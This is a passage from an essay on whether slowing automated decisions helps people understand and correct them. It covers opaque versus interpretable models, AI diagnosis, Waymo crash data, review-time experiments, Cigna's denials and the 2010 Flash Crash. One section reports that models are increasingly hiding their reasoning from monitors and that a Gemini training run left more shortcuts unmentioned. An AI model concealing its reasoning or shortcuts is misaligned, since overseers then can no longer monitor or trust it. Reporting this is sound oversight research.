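He recommends that regulators approve each system for a specific task, much as they approve a drug for a particular condition, rather than trust any system that scores well. The system's makers would first test it on varied data and compare it with normal care in trials that measure patients' outcomes. Audits would continue once hospitals were using it.

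Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than other models, but ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. It did so because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the ranking to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger, so Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

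London replies that the ranking was correct about who dies under normal care, and that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs care. He is right, and his approval rule would have forbidden that use. But the researchers discovered the danger because a readable model trained on the same records contained the pattern behind it as an explicit rule. Without that model, the hospital might not have learned of the danger until patients died.

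### Rudin's simpler models

London's argument matters most when the opaque model is more accurate. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people assume this far too readily. She posted *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* in 2018, shortly before London's essay appeared, and a journal published it in 2019. The paper therefore challenges his assumption but was not written in response to his essay.

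Rudin finds little difference in accuracy between simple and complex models when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and number of arrests. On a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Larger gains came from reading the models, spotting errors in the data and fixing them.

Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It takes more than 130 inputs, and its maker keeps the formula secret. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

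- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

A computer found these rules by minimising a single quantity:

**share of cases the model gets wrong + λ × number of rules**

The number λ sets how much a rule must reduce errors for the computer to add it. If λ is 0.01, the rule must reduce errors by at least one percentage point. Finding the best set of rules can be a very hard calculation, but for the Florida data it took less than a minute.

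Simple models also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. With three entries, it is about 3%, and a defendant can check all three himself.

Rudin is much less hopeful about explaining an opaque model after the fact. Such explanations usually come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation matches the original 90% of the time, a reader can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong. Even an imitation that matches every prediction can do so for different reasons than the original. Because race correlates with age and criminal history in American data, an imitation could make it look as if a model relied on race when it didn't.

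*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* defends these approximations on the grounds that they can make doctors and AI more accurate together, even if they do not reproduce the AI's reasoning. That is a good reason to show them to a doctor who can check the patient, but a weaker reason to send one to a defendant as the basis for a decision about him.

Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. London could accept either rule, since neither sacrifices accuracy. They therefore disagree largely about how often a simple model is good enough, and the milder rule would help settle that case by case.

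Speed and understanding conflict much less where a simple model is good enough. A reviewer can apply three rules to a file in under a minute, so the same staff can check many more decisions. In 2018 Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a fully opaque model. That position is harder to defend in 2026, because interviewing a patient or driving a taxi through San Francisco takes more than a short list of rules.

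### Diagnosis without an explanation

Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026, is impressive evidence for London's side. The system scored 83.2% on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist doctors scored 36.1%. On 325 emergency department cases, it scored 80.3% and the doctors scored 46.8%, according to the summary quoted in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026).

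An earlier paper on the project, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains how the evaluation works. The doctor or AI system starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model answers from the patient's file. This is closer to real diagnosis than a multiple-choice exam, because choosing the wrong test can mislead the doctor or system.

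The results show that AI can far outperform a generalist working alone on these simulated cases, but not that it outperforms a hospital. Difficult cases usually go to specialists or teams, whom the study did not test, as UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* adds that the language model holding the case file could invent an answer if the file lacked one. When clinicians rechecked 71 of the emergency records, they corrected the official diagnosis in 13, or 18%, and that many errors in the answer key make a score of 80% harder to interpret.

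MAI-DxO simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and challenge one another. A patient could read their discussion, but it is a poor guide to why the system does well. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the difficult cases with only a short prompt and no panel. According to UA.News, the panel added about four percentage points and made the tests cheaper, but it made no significant difference in the emergency cases. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from a model whose workings nobody can fully explain.

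Evidence from real patients is starting to appear. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports on a separate study in *Science* by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Microsoft plans its own study at Beth Israel of consenting patients using the system alongside their normal care. That is closer to what London asked for, though he would also want to know whether the patients got better.

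### Driving by the numbers

By June 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports the company's estimate that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,025.

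The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently reached a similar result, finding 81% fewer injury crashes over 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024. The reduction was 68% for all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) shows that the benefit varied widely between cities, with reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, and a slight increase in Austin, where the sample was small.

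The comparison has some flaws. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the cars in the IIHS study did not use freeways, where people have 22% of their police-reported crashes, and that they often drove empty, which left fewer people to injure. Some critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that new cars with automatic emergency braking will naturally do better than an average fleet that includes many old ones. These flaws could shrink the advantage, but they seem unlikely to erase a gap of 80%.

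A good average can also hide harm to a particular group. A self-driving car could protect its passengers well but be worse than a human driver at noticing cyclists. Waymo's cars do not seem to have this problem. Clubic reports that their injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. People who judge a system by its results need this kind of breakdown. For software that closes couriers' accounts, the breakdown might compare workers who speak English well with those who don't.

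These figures justify putting the cars on the road, but they don't explain why a particular car hit a particular cyclist. The cyclist will want to know what went wrong and who will pay.

Measuring results takes human time too. In *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers coded written crash reports by hand, and they warn this will become unsustainable as fleets grow. They want better national data on crashes and mileage. Without it, judging systems by results could hit the same limit on review capacity as judging individual decisions.

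### How long a good record takes to earn

Rare harms take a long time to measure. If fatal crashes happen at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that a car is safer than that rate, the chance of such a clean record by luck must fall to 5%:

**e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = 3.0 ÷ r**

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, so a new version of its software would need more than 16 months to drive that far. Injury crashes are much more common. Human drivers would have about 190 in 50 million miles, so a serious decline in Waymo's performance would show up within a few months.

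A safety record applies to the version of the software that produced it. If a company replaced its driving software every six months, no version would be in use long enough for its death rate to show that it was safe. The company would have to show that each version was similar enough to the last for the earlier record to apply, or introduce it gradually and track the more common kinds of crash. People who care only about results therefore have their own reason to slow the release of new systems, because they need enough time to see the results.

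They also need a way to find out what the right answer was. A crash is obvious, and a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. But if nobody appeals a wrongful deactivation, the platform records it as a successful fraud check, so London's approach works much less well there unless somebody re-examines a sample of deactivations.

### Reading a model from the inside

Automated oversight would be easier to trust if AI could give a reliable account of its own decisions. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that efforts to understand models were in a race with efforts to make them more capable. He hoped researchers would be able to examine a model much as doctors use an MRI scan, perhaps within five to ten years, but feared that extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably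 detect most problems in models by 2027.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced some of the steps a model took to reach its answers. When it added 36 and 59, one part estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. That explanation would have satisfied most readers, but it was not how the model had found the answer.

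The tools gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. At that pace, investigators could use interpretability to help study an important failure, but not to explain a million benefit decisions a day.

Capability has advanced faster since then, as the medical results and the 123 sets of proofs suggest. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that no other method could yet fully replace reading a model's visible reasoning. Amodei's deadline has not passed, but understanding clearly lags behind capability.

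### When the visible reasoning stops helping

Visible reasoning is an attractive form of explanation because another program can read it as fast as the model writes it. The institute found that it is becoming less informative. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. In the institute's tests, a monitor that saw only the models' actions also caught recent models less often than earlier ones. This is a problem for any plan to enforce rules by having software monitor other software.

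Google discovered by accident how training can make a model's written reasoning misleading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that was meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but mistakenly applied the penalty to its written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of all its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have overestimated how much its behaviour had improved.

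Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, partly for this reason. The accident also suggests a risk for laws that require explanations. If a company trained its software to write deactivation notices that regulators accepted, the software might learn to give acceptable reasons without making better decisions. Regulators would have to check the reasons against the evidence, which would bring back some of the human work.

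The evidence so far is discouraging for any company that hopes to hand that judgement to a more capable AI. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 4% of the time. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

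These scores measure agreement with experts, who may be wrong, and judging research is harder than checking most benefit claims. Still, the newer models were no better at judging research, though they were more capable in many other respects. In the software proofs, Claude could produce sound work for 123 libraries because a simple program could reject every mistake. No such program exists for deciding which of two research plans is wiser, or whether a courier's excuse is believable.

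### What an accurate system still owes

A courier who wrongly loses her account can accept that the software makes fewer mistakes than human managers would and still want to know why she lost it. In an essay for the United Nations University, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that a decision can be "statistically optimal and still be unjust" if nobody can explain it or answer for it.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a fuller argument in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, people's ability to look after their own interests in dealing with institutions. They need to know the rules so they can plan around them, and how an institution applied those rules so they can object to mistakes. An opaque system takes this ability away even from people it treats correctly. For example, a courier who deserved a warning cannot improve if she doesn't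 know what she did wrong.

London's comparison with aspirin has a weakness. A patient wants the drug to work, can refuse it, and usually shares the doctor's goal. A platform that closes an account is using its power over someone who may want to keep it open. The fact that a good record can justify offering a treatment doesn't mean it can justify using power in this way.

Supporters of fast systems can reply that requiring explanations can also harm people. If cities had kept Waymo's cars off the road until somebody could explain their every move, there might have been about 840 more injury crashes. The people hurt in those crashes would also have had a complaint, though nobody could have named them in advance. The reply is convincing for cars but much weaker for couriers, because their platforms can usually wait a day.

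People are owed a justification for a decision, but it need not describe how software reached it. An appeal court can decide a case again and give its own reasons without reconstructing the first judge's thinking. A benefits agency could likewise publish its rules, use opaque software to pick out cases that seem to break them, and have a person decide afresh whenever someone objects. That person would have to justify the result from the rules and the evidence, without citing the software's score. If she couldn't, the agency would have to restore any payments it had stopped.

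This would give people most of what Vredenburgh wants them to have. They would know the rules, and anyone who objected would get reasons that another person could dispute. It would fail if the software's accuracy depended on patterns that no published rule captures. A reviewer might then be unable to justify many of its correct decisions, and the agency would have to give up either some accuracy or the promise of reasons. When a decision takes away someone's income, the agency should give up the accuracy, because people can't defend themselves against a pattern they can't see.

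The agency would also need enough people to decide the disputed cases again before the claimant missed her rent.

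## Does more time help people understand and correct machine decisions?

Hiring that official and giving her enough time will help the claimant only if she uses the time well. Minimum review times and many other proposals for slowing decisions also depend on reviewers using the time well. If a reviewer with five minutes agrees with the software as often as one with ten seconds, the longer review costs much more money and achieves nothing.

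Researchers usually test whether more time helps by giving people AI advice that is sometimes wrong. They then measure *overreliance*, the share of wrong advice that people accept, as an indicator of automation bias. Experiments have made people wait for the advice, given them longer to decide, or put a clock on the screen, and the results have varied.

### Waiting for the advice

In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) ran online and in-person studies in which people did simple visual recognition tasks with an algorithm's help. Some people got the advice quickly and others had to wait for it. With a slow algorithm, people followed good advice more and bad advice "somewhat less". In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

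These studies are the most direct support for slowing a machine down, because they isolated the effect of speed. However, oversight depends mostly on rejecting bad advice, and the effect on that was the weaker of the two.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to make people think harder about an AI's suggestions, one of which was a wait. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. The others either waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, gave their own answer before seeing it, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

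When the AI was wrong, people who saw the suggestion at once accepted its choice of ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the three thinking designs. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

Those figures combine all three designs, so they do not show the effect of the wait alone. The designs did not differ significantly, but that is only weak evidence that waiting works as well as answering first.

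People who had no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions. People who saw the AI's wrong suggestion did much worse, even when the experimenters pushed them to think. When Buçinca and colleagues counted every question, including those where the AI was right, the thinking designs made no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%).

### Longer to decide

Extra time might still help a reviewer move away from a machine's answer she has already seen. Psychologists call the pull of that first answer *anchoring*. Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, trained 47 online workers to predict whether a student would pass a class, then gave them 36 more students along with an AI's predictions. Each worker had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, depending on the part of the test, and could not move on early. For eight of the students, the experimenters had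 reversed a correct AI prediction.

People rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. That is a large improvement, but the estimate is imprecise. The fitted trend was about one percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8 points, so 15 more seconds could raise the rejection rate by anywhere from 1.5 to 27 points.

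A second experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging. One group had 25 seconds to answer when the AI was unsure of its prediction and 10 seconds when it was confident. A second group had 17.5 seconds every time. When the AI was unsure and wrong, the first group got 37.5% of the answers right and the second got 36.4%, so the extra time alone made almost no difference. Another group had the same 25 seconds but was also told that the AI's confidence was low, and it got 43.8% right. No group was told the AI's confidence without getting extra time, so we can't tell whether that information would have helped on its own.

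People who also had 25 seconds but worked without the AI got 61.8% of those answers right. Seeing a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by far more than the extra time raised it.

Overall accuracy was about 61% or 62% in every group. Rastogi and colleagues give a formula that helps to explain how people can catch more errors without becoming more accurate. For a yes-or-no decision:

**accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)**

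Here *a* is the share of the AI's advice that is right, *r* is the share of right advice that people accept, and *w* is the share of wrong advice that they accept. Extra time is meant to lower *w*, but if it makes people more sceptical of all advice, it will lower *r* too.

Suppose a benefits agency's software proposes ending 1,000 people's payments, and 950 of those proposals are correct. Hurried reviewers accept 96% of the correct proposals and 60% of the wrong ones. Reviewers with more time accept 92% and 40%:

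| | Hurried | More time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful terminations let through | 30 | 20 |
| Correct terminations blocked | 38 | 76 |
| Decisions that are right | 93.2% | 90.4% |

The slower reviewers save ten households from wrongly losing income, but they wrongly continue payments in 38 more cases, so their accuracy falls. Whether the extra time helped depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which accuracy doesn't measure. If wrongly ending someone's payments is more than 3.8 times as bad as wrongly continuing them (38 ÷ 10), the agency should prefer the slower reviewers.

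The numbers in the table are invented, but people do seem to make this trade. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer were better at rejecting wrong advice and worse at accepting right advice. The researchers measured how long people took instead of assigning it, so the difficulty of the questions may explain part of the pattern. People also took longer when the stakes were higher, but they deferred to wrong AI advice slightly more than when the stakes were lower. This difference was not statistically significant, but if it is real, people may have spent the extra time reassuring themselves.

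### Working against the clock

Too little time may do harm even if extra time does little good. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked online participants to play doctor to sick aliens, choosing medicines using rules shown on the screen. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a poorer one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw a countdown for the whole session and a timer for the recommended 60 seconds per patient, which they could exceed without penalty.

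In the larger of two experiments, with 316 people, those who saw the AI's recommendation first accepted poor or wrong advice 41% of the time without timers and 59% with them. The timers also reduced their time per patient from 76 seconds to 41, but their accuracy fell only slightly, from 77% to 74%. Among people with no AI, accuracy fell from 66% to 51% with timers.

So the AI prevented most of the damage that hurrying would have done, which is a real benefit. But the result is worrying for oversight, because the hurried doctors performed well by handing more of the decision to the machine, and an employer who looked at their accuracy would not have noticed.

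The smaller experiment, with 159 people, did not find a clear effect. Each person alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. People accepted bad advice 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Swaroop and colleagues suspect that the design hid the effect, because people who had worked one timed shift kept hurrying after the timers disappeared. If the same happens in offices, reviewers may not slow down right after a manager abolishes a quota.

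Here are the experiments on wrong advice together:

| Experiment | People in it | What changed | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | 199 | Advice at once → made to think | 64% → 48% |
| Rastogi and colleagues, first | 47 | 10 → 25 seconds | 52% → 33% |
| Rastogi and colleagues, second (AI unsure) | 479 | 17.5 → 25 seconds | 64% → 63% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, first | 159 | Timers → no timers | 56% → 51% |
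| Swaroop and colleagues, second | 316 | Timers → no timers | 59% → 41% |

Every row favors slower decisions, but two of the changes are small enough to be chance, and the row with the most people shows almost no change. The tasks were also short, and the online workers who did them had no professional stake in their answers.

Experts behave somewhat differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. They judged half of the images under time pressure. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's estimate.

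Time pressure made those switches worse, though not more common. Hurried experts leaned more heavily on the AI and ended up further from the truth. With only 28 experts, the study could have been too small to detect a modest change in frequency. Still, in a laboratory that reports percentages, slowing down may reduce the size of mistakes more than their number.

Time pressure doesn't always make people rely more on the machine. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work by Cao and colleagues, in which people answered first, then saw the AI's advice and decided whether to change their answer. Giving people less time for that second step usually made them rely on the AI less. One explanation that would fit both results is that hurried people stick with whichever answer came first, whether it was the AI's or their own.

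### Chatbots that pause

Many language models take longer to answer hard questions. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a pause changes what people do in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*. They gave 240 people writing and advice tasks to do with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, and delayed the start of each reply by 2, 9 or 20 seconds.

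The delay had no detectable effect on how many prompts people sent or how often they copied the model's text. But people rated the replies as more thoughtful after a longer wait, with an average of 5.76 on a seven-point scale after 2 seconds and 6.11 after 20, though the same model had written them all. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Only five described using the time productively, for instance to reread the instructions.

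Park's interviewees reflected while they waited, but most of Tan's participants did not. The two studies don't contradict each other outright, because Tan and colleagues planted no errors and so could not measure whether the pause helped anyone catch one. But their result suggests that slowing a machine as a safeguard could make people trust a wrong answer more, if they take the delay as a sign of careful thought.

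An earlier study, *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020), found the opposite, that people trusted slow algorithms less. The researchers attributed this to a belief that prediction is hard for humans and easy for algorithms, which leads people to see effort as a good sign only in a human. Chatbots that visibly "think" may have changed that expectation. In both studies, people judged quality by a delay that was unrelated to it.

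*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) reports the most useful recent experiment, which tested the effect of when people see the AI's work. The researchers gave 393 people a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and asked them to write an essay justifying a decision about a civic problem. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it.

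With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who started alone, but with 30 minutes they wrote worse ones. The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the work of those who started alone and did very little for those with early access, who also remembered less of the documents when they had 30 minutes.

This task resembles what a caseworker does with a long file and a software summary, though it is not quite the same as checking a machine's decision. The result suggests that a benefits agency could triple its review times and gain almost nothing if caseworkers read the summary first. The caseworkers might not notice the problem. When Zhi and colleagues asked people to assess their own critical thinking, the answers hardly differed between the groups.

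### Who benefits, and who minds

Some people gain much more from slowing down than others. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. The half who enjoy it more and the half who enjoy it less both got better at spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. On the harder task of also choosing the best replacement, those who enjoy it more improved from 2% to 11%, while the others went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. A forced pause may therefore widen the gap between the two groups.

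Swaroop and colleagues got a more hopeful result when they divided people by how readily they accepted bad advice from an AI. Among those who accepted it most, answering before seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70% under time pressure. The others were about as accurate either way, and answering first mostly slowed them down. The analysis was exploratory, so it should be repeated before an employer relies on it. But people's reliance on the AI was fairly stable from the first half of the session to the second, so an organisation could in principle slow down only the people who need it.

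The more experienced pathologists depended less on the AI, as did those who were more confident when working alone. But greater confidence during the assisted round was associated with greater dependence. A supervisor who asks reviewers how sure they are would therefore need to ask before they see the software's answer.

Users tend to dislike being slowed down. Participants in the carbohydrate study found the designs that made them think more complex than getting the answer at once, and the more people trusted and liked a design, the worse they generally did with it when the AI was wrong. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), most people wanted to use the fastest system and rejected the slowest. Short waits are less of a problem when people expect them. Only about 7% of those who noticed GPT-4o's delays described them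 as frustrating or disruptive.

If a company lets its customers choose, it will probably end up with the design that makes errors easiest to miss. This gives regulators a reason to require designs that slow users down where a mistake could cost someone their income, but not in low-stakes products such as recipe apps.

### A hundred hours at Cigna

In some workplaces, people have so little time that the psychology hardly matters. Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 denials, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, the denials would have taken 25,000 hours. Over two months of six-hour working days, 100 hours is less than half of one doctor's time, while 25,000 hours is the full-time work of about 100 doctors.

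Nobody can judge a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, and according to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors signed without opening the patients' files. Cigna had set up a process in which checking was not part of the job, so it would be a little misleading to call this automation bias, which means failing to check adequately when one could.

Cigna defends PXDX as simple code-matching software that runs after treatment, but that makes it harder to understand why a doctor signs the denials. Somebody has to read the file if the decision needs medical judgement, but if matching the codes is enough, the doctor adds nothing, and the company could openly call the denial automatic and offer a quick appeal.

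Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, arguing that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director. In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the case and let others go ahead. The judge considered only whether the allegations would make a legal case if they were true, so the ruling did not settle whether Cigna had broken the law.

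In 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that personnel often spent about twenty seconds approving a human target proposed by an AI system. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examine each target independently.

### Green's doubts about oversight

A 2022 study by Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, because they fail to recognise when the algorithm is wrong and override it in the wrong cases. He argued that lack of time is not the main problem. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as saying that the policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

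Green also thinks these policies do harm. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the official who approves its decisions, and blame her when something goes wrong. Giving her ten more minutes would make the arrangement look more respectable but might not make it work. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public approves the system.

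The experiments on time mostly support him. People who were made to think still accepted nearly half of the AI's wrong suggestions about food. Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks. Where the AI was better than people, adding a person tended to lower performance, which suggests that oversight could become harder to justify as systems improve.

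But that comparison is with the better of the two on average, and an agency wants a reviewer for the cases where the software is wrong. The experiments also show that the same people catch more errors under some arrangements than others. Green therefore seems right to demand evidence, but an agency that tested its oversight and found it poor could try other arrangements before giving up on it.

One alternative to giving people more time is to have them use it differently. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline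 cases. Someone who picked out ten doubtful answers could give each one up to two minutes.

The workshops recorded people's experiences and did not measure how many errors they caught. Concentrating on doubtful cases also misses errors that the software makes with high confidence. But people find those cases hard too. In the second student experiment, people working alone got only 29.8% of the answers right where the AI was wrong with high confidence. An agency would probably have to find such errors through appeals.

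Faas and colleagues take four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, self-control (she should not be exhausted, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly. Time is not on the list, but it seems necessary for gaining that knowledge. More time could also help an exhausted overseer, but it wouldn't let her overturn a decision if her manager had forbidden her to.

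### Answering for the decision

The evidence on motivation is more hopeful. In 1996, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues reported two studies of people using automated aids in simulated flights, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check that it was working correctly and made fewer errors from trusting it.

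These results compare people who felt accountable with people who didn't. Pilots who feel responsible may check their instruments because they are conscientious, so telling a careless pilot that he is accountable might change nothing. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick addressed this in an experiment published in 2000 by telling students what they would have to answer for. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of this kind.

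The effect of accountability therefore depends on what people are held accountable for. If the benefits agency judges its reviewers on how many files they close, accountability will make them hurry. For accountability to make them careful, the agency would have to reopen a sample of closed files and judge reviewers on what it finds.

It would also be unfair to hold people accountable without giving them time. If Cigna had made a doctor personally responsible for every wrong denial, he still could not have checked them at 1.2 seconds each. He could only have refused to sign, or signed and hoped the denials were right. He would have been the kind of scapegoat Green warns about, so reviewers who are held accountable should also have the right to delay a decision until they have finished reviewing it.

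### What the time is for

A reviewer needs at least enough time to read the evidence and compare it with the decision. Without that time, the reviewer's approval is worthless. The review can take anywhere from under a minute for a model as simple as Rudin's to perhaps a morning for a disputed disability claim.

Beyond that minimum, more time brings only modest and unreliable gains, and it is not enough by itself. The best-supported addition is to let reviewers form their own view before they see the software's answer, and preferably write it down with reasons. They also need the full file and the authority to reverse the decision, and they should be held accountable for accuracy. No experiment has tested all these measures together in a working office, so an agency that adopted them would have to keep measuring how many errors its reviewers catch.

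All of these experiments gave the extra time to the person checking the machine, rather than to the person affected by its decision. The case for delay is different for the affected person, and probably stronger. Lucy M., for example, had no anchoring to overcome, because she already knew that she had delivered the order.

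## What speed limits have done in financial markets

Most experiments on review time used short, artificial tasks. Stock exchanges have limited the speed of trading since 1988, with real money at stake, so their record is longer and more realistic. The limits have had three aims: to stop price falls from causing further falls, to remove the profit from being slightly faster than everyone else, and to give people time to understand what is happening. A limit can achieve one of these aims without helping with the others.

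### Four and a half minutes in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 20 minutes, without any news that could explain it. The main official account of this "Flash Crash" is a joint report by the staff of the SEC, which regulates stock markets, and the CFTC, which regulates futures.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that lets investors bet on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Investors were already nervous, and the main indices had fallen more than 4% since the previous day. Standing orders to buy the E-mini had also fallen, from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, Gregg Berman of the SEC said in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), a speech about the investigation.

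At 2:32 p.m. the fund company Waddell & Reed began using an automated program to sell 75,000 contracts. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The sale took about 19 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts when its methods took account of price and time.

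By 2:45, standing orders to buy had dropped to about 1,000 contracts, and the E-mini had lost around 5% in four minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) halted E-mini trading for five seconds. The price began to recover almost at once.

Many individual shares then did much worse. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Many trading firms had stopped buying because prices were moving so fast that the firms could not tell whether they were real or a fault in the data. Berman was struck that when Procter & Gamble was down 23%, there was not $25 million in the whole market to buy its shares. The shares fell further, to 36% down, then rose more than 25% in five minutes.

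The traders' confusion therefore helped cause the second part of the crash. They withdrew because they did not understand what was happening, and their withdrawal made prices fall further.

### Five months to explain it

The regulators published a preliminary report after 12 days, but it offered no real explanation. Every exchange kept its records differently, and a dedicated SEC team needed three months to assemble the share orders in one database. More than 20 staff interviewed trading firms during that time. The plunge had lasted four and a half minutes. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* gives the final report's release date as 30 September, 147 days later.

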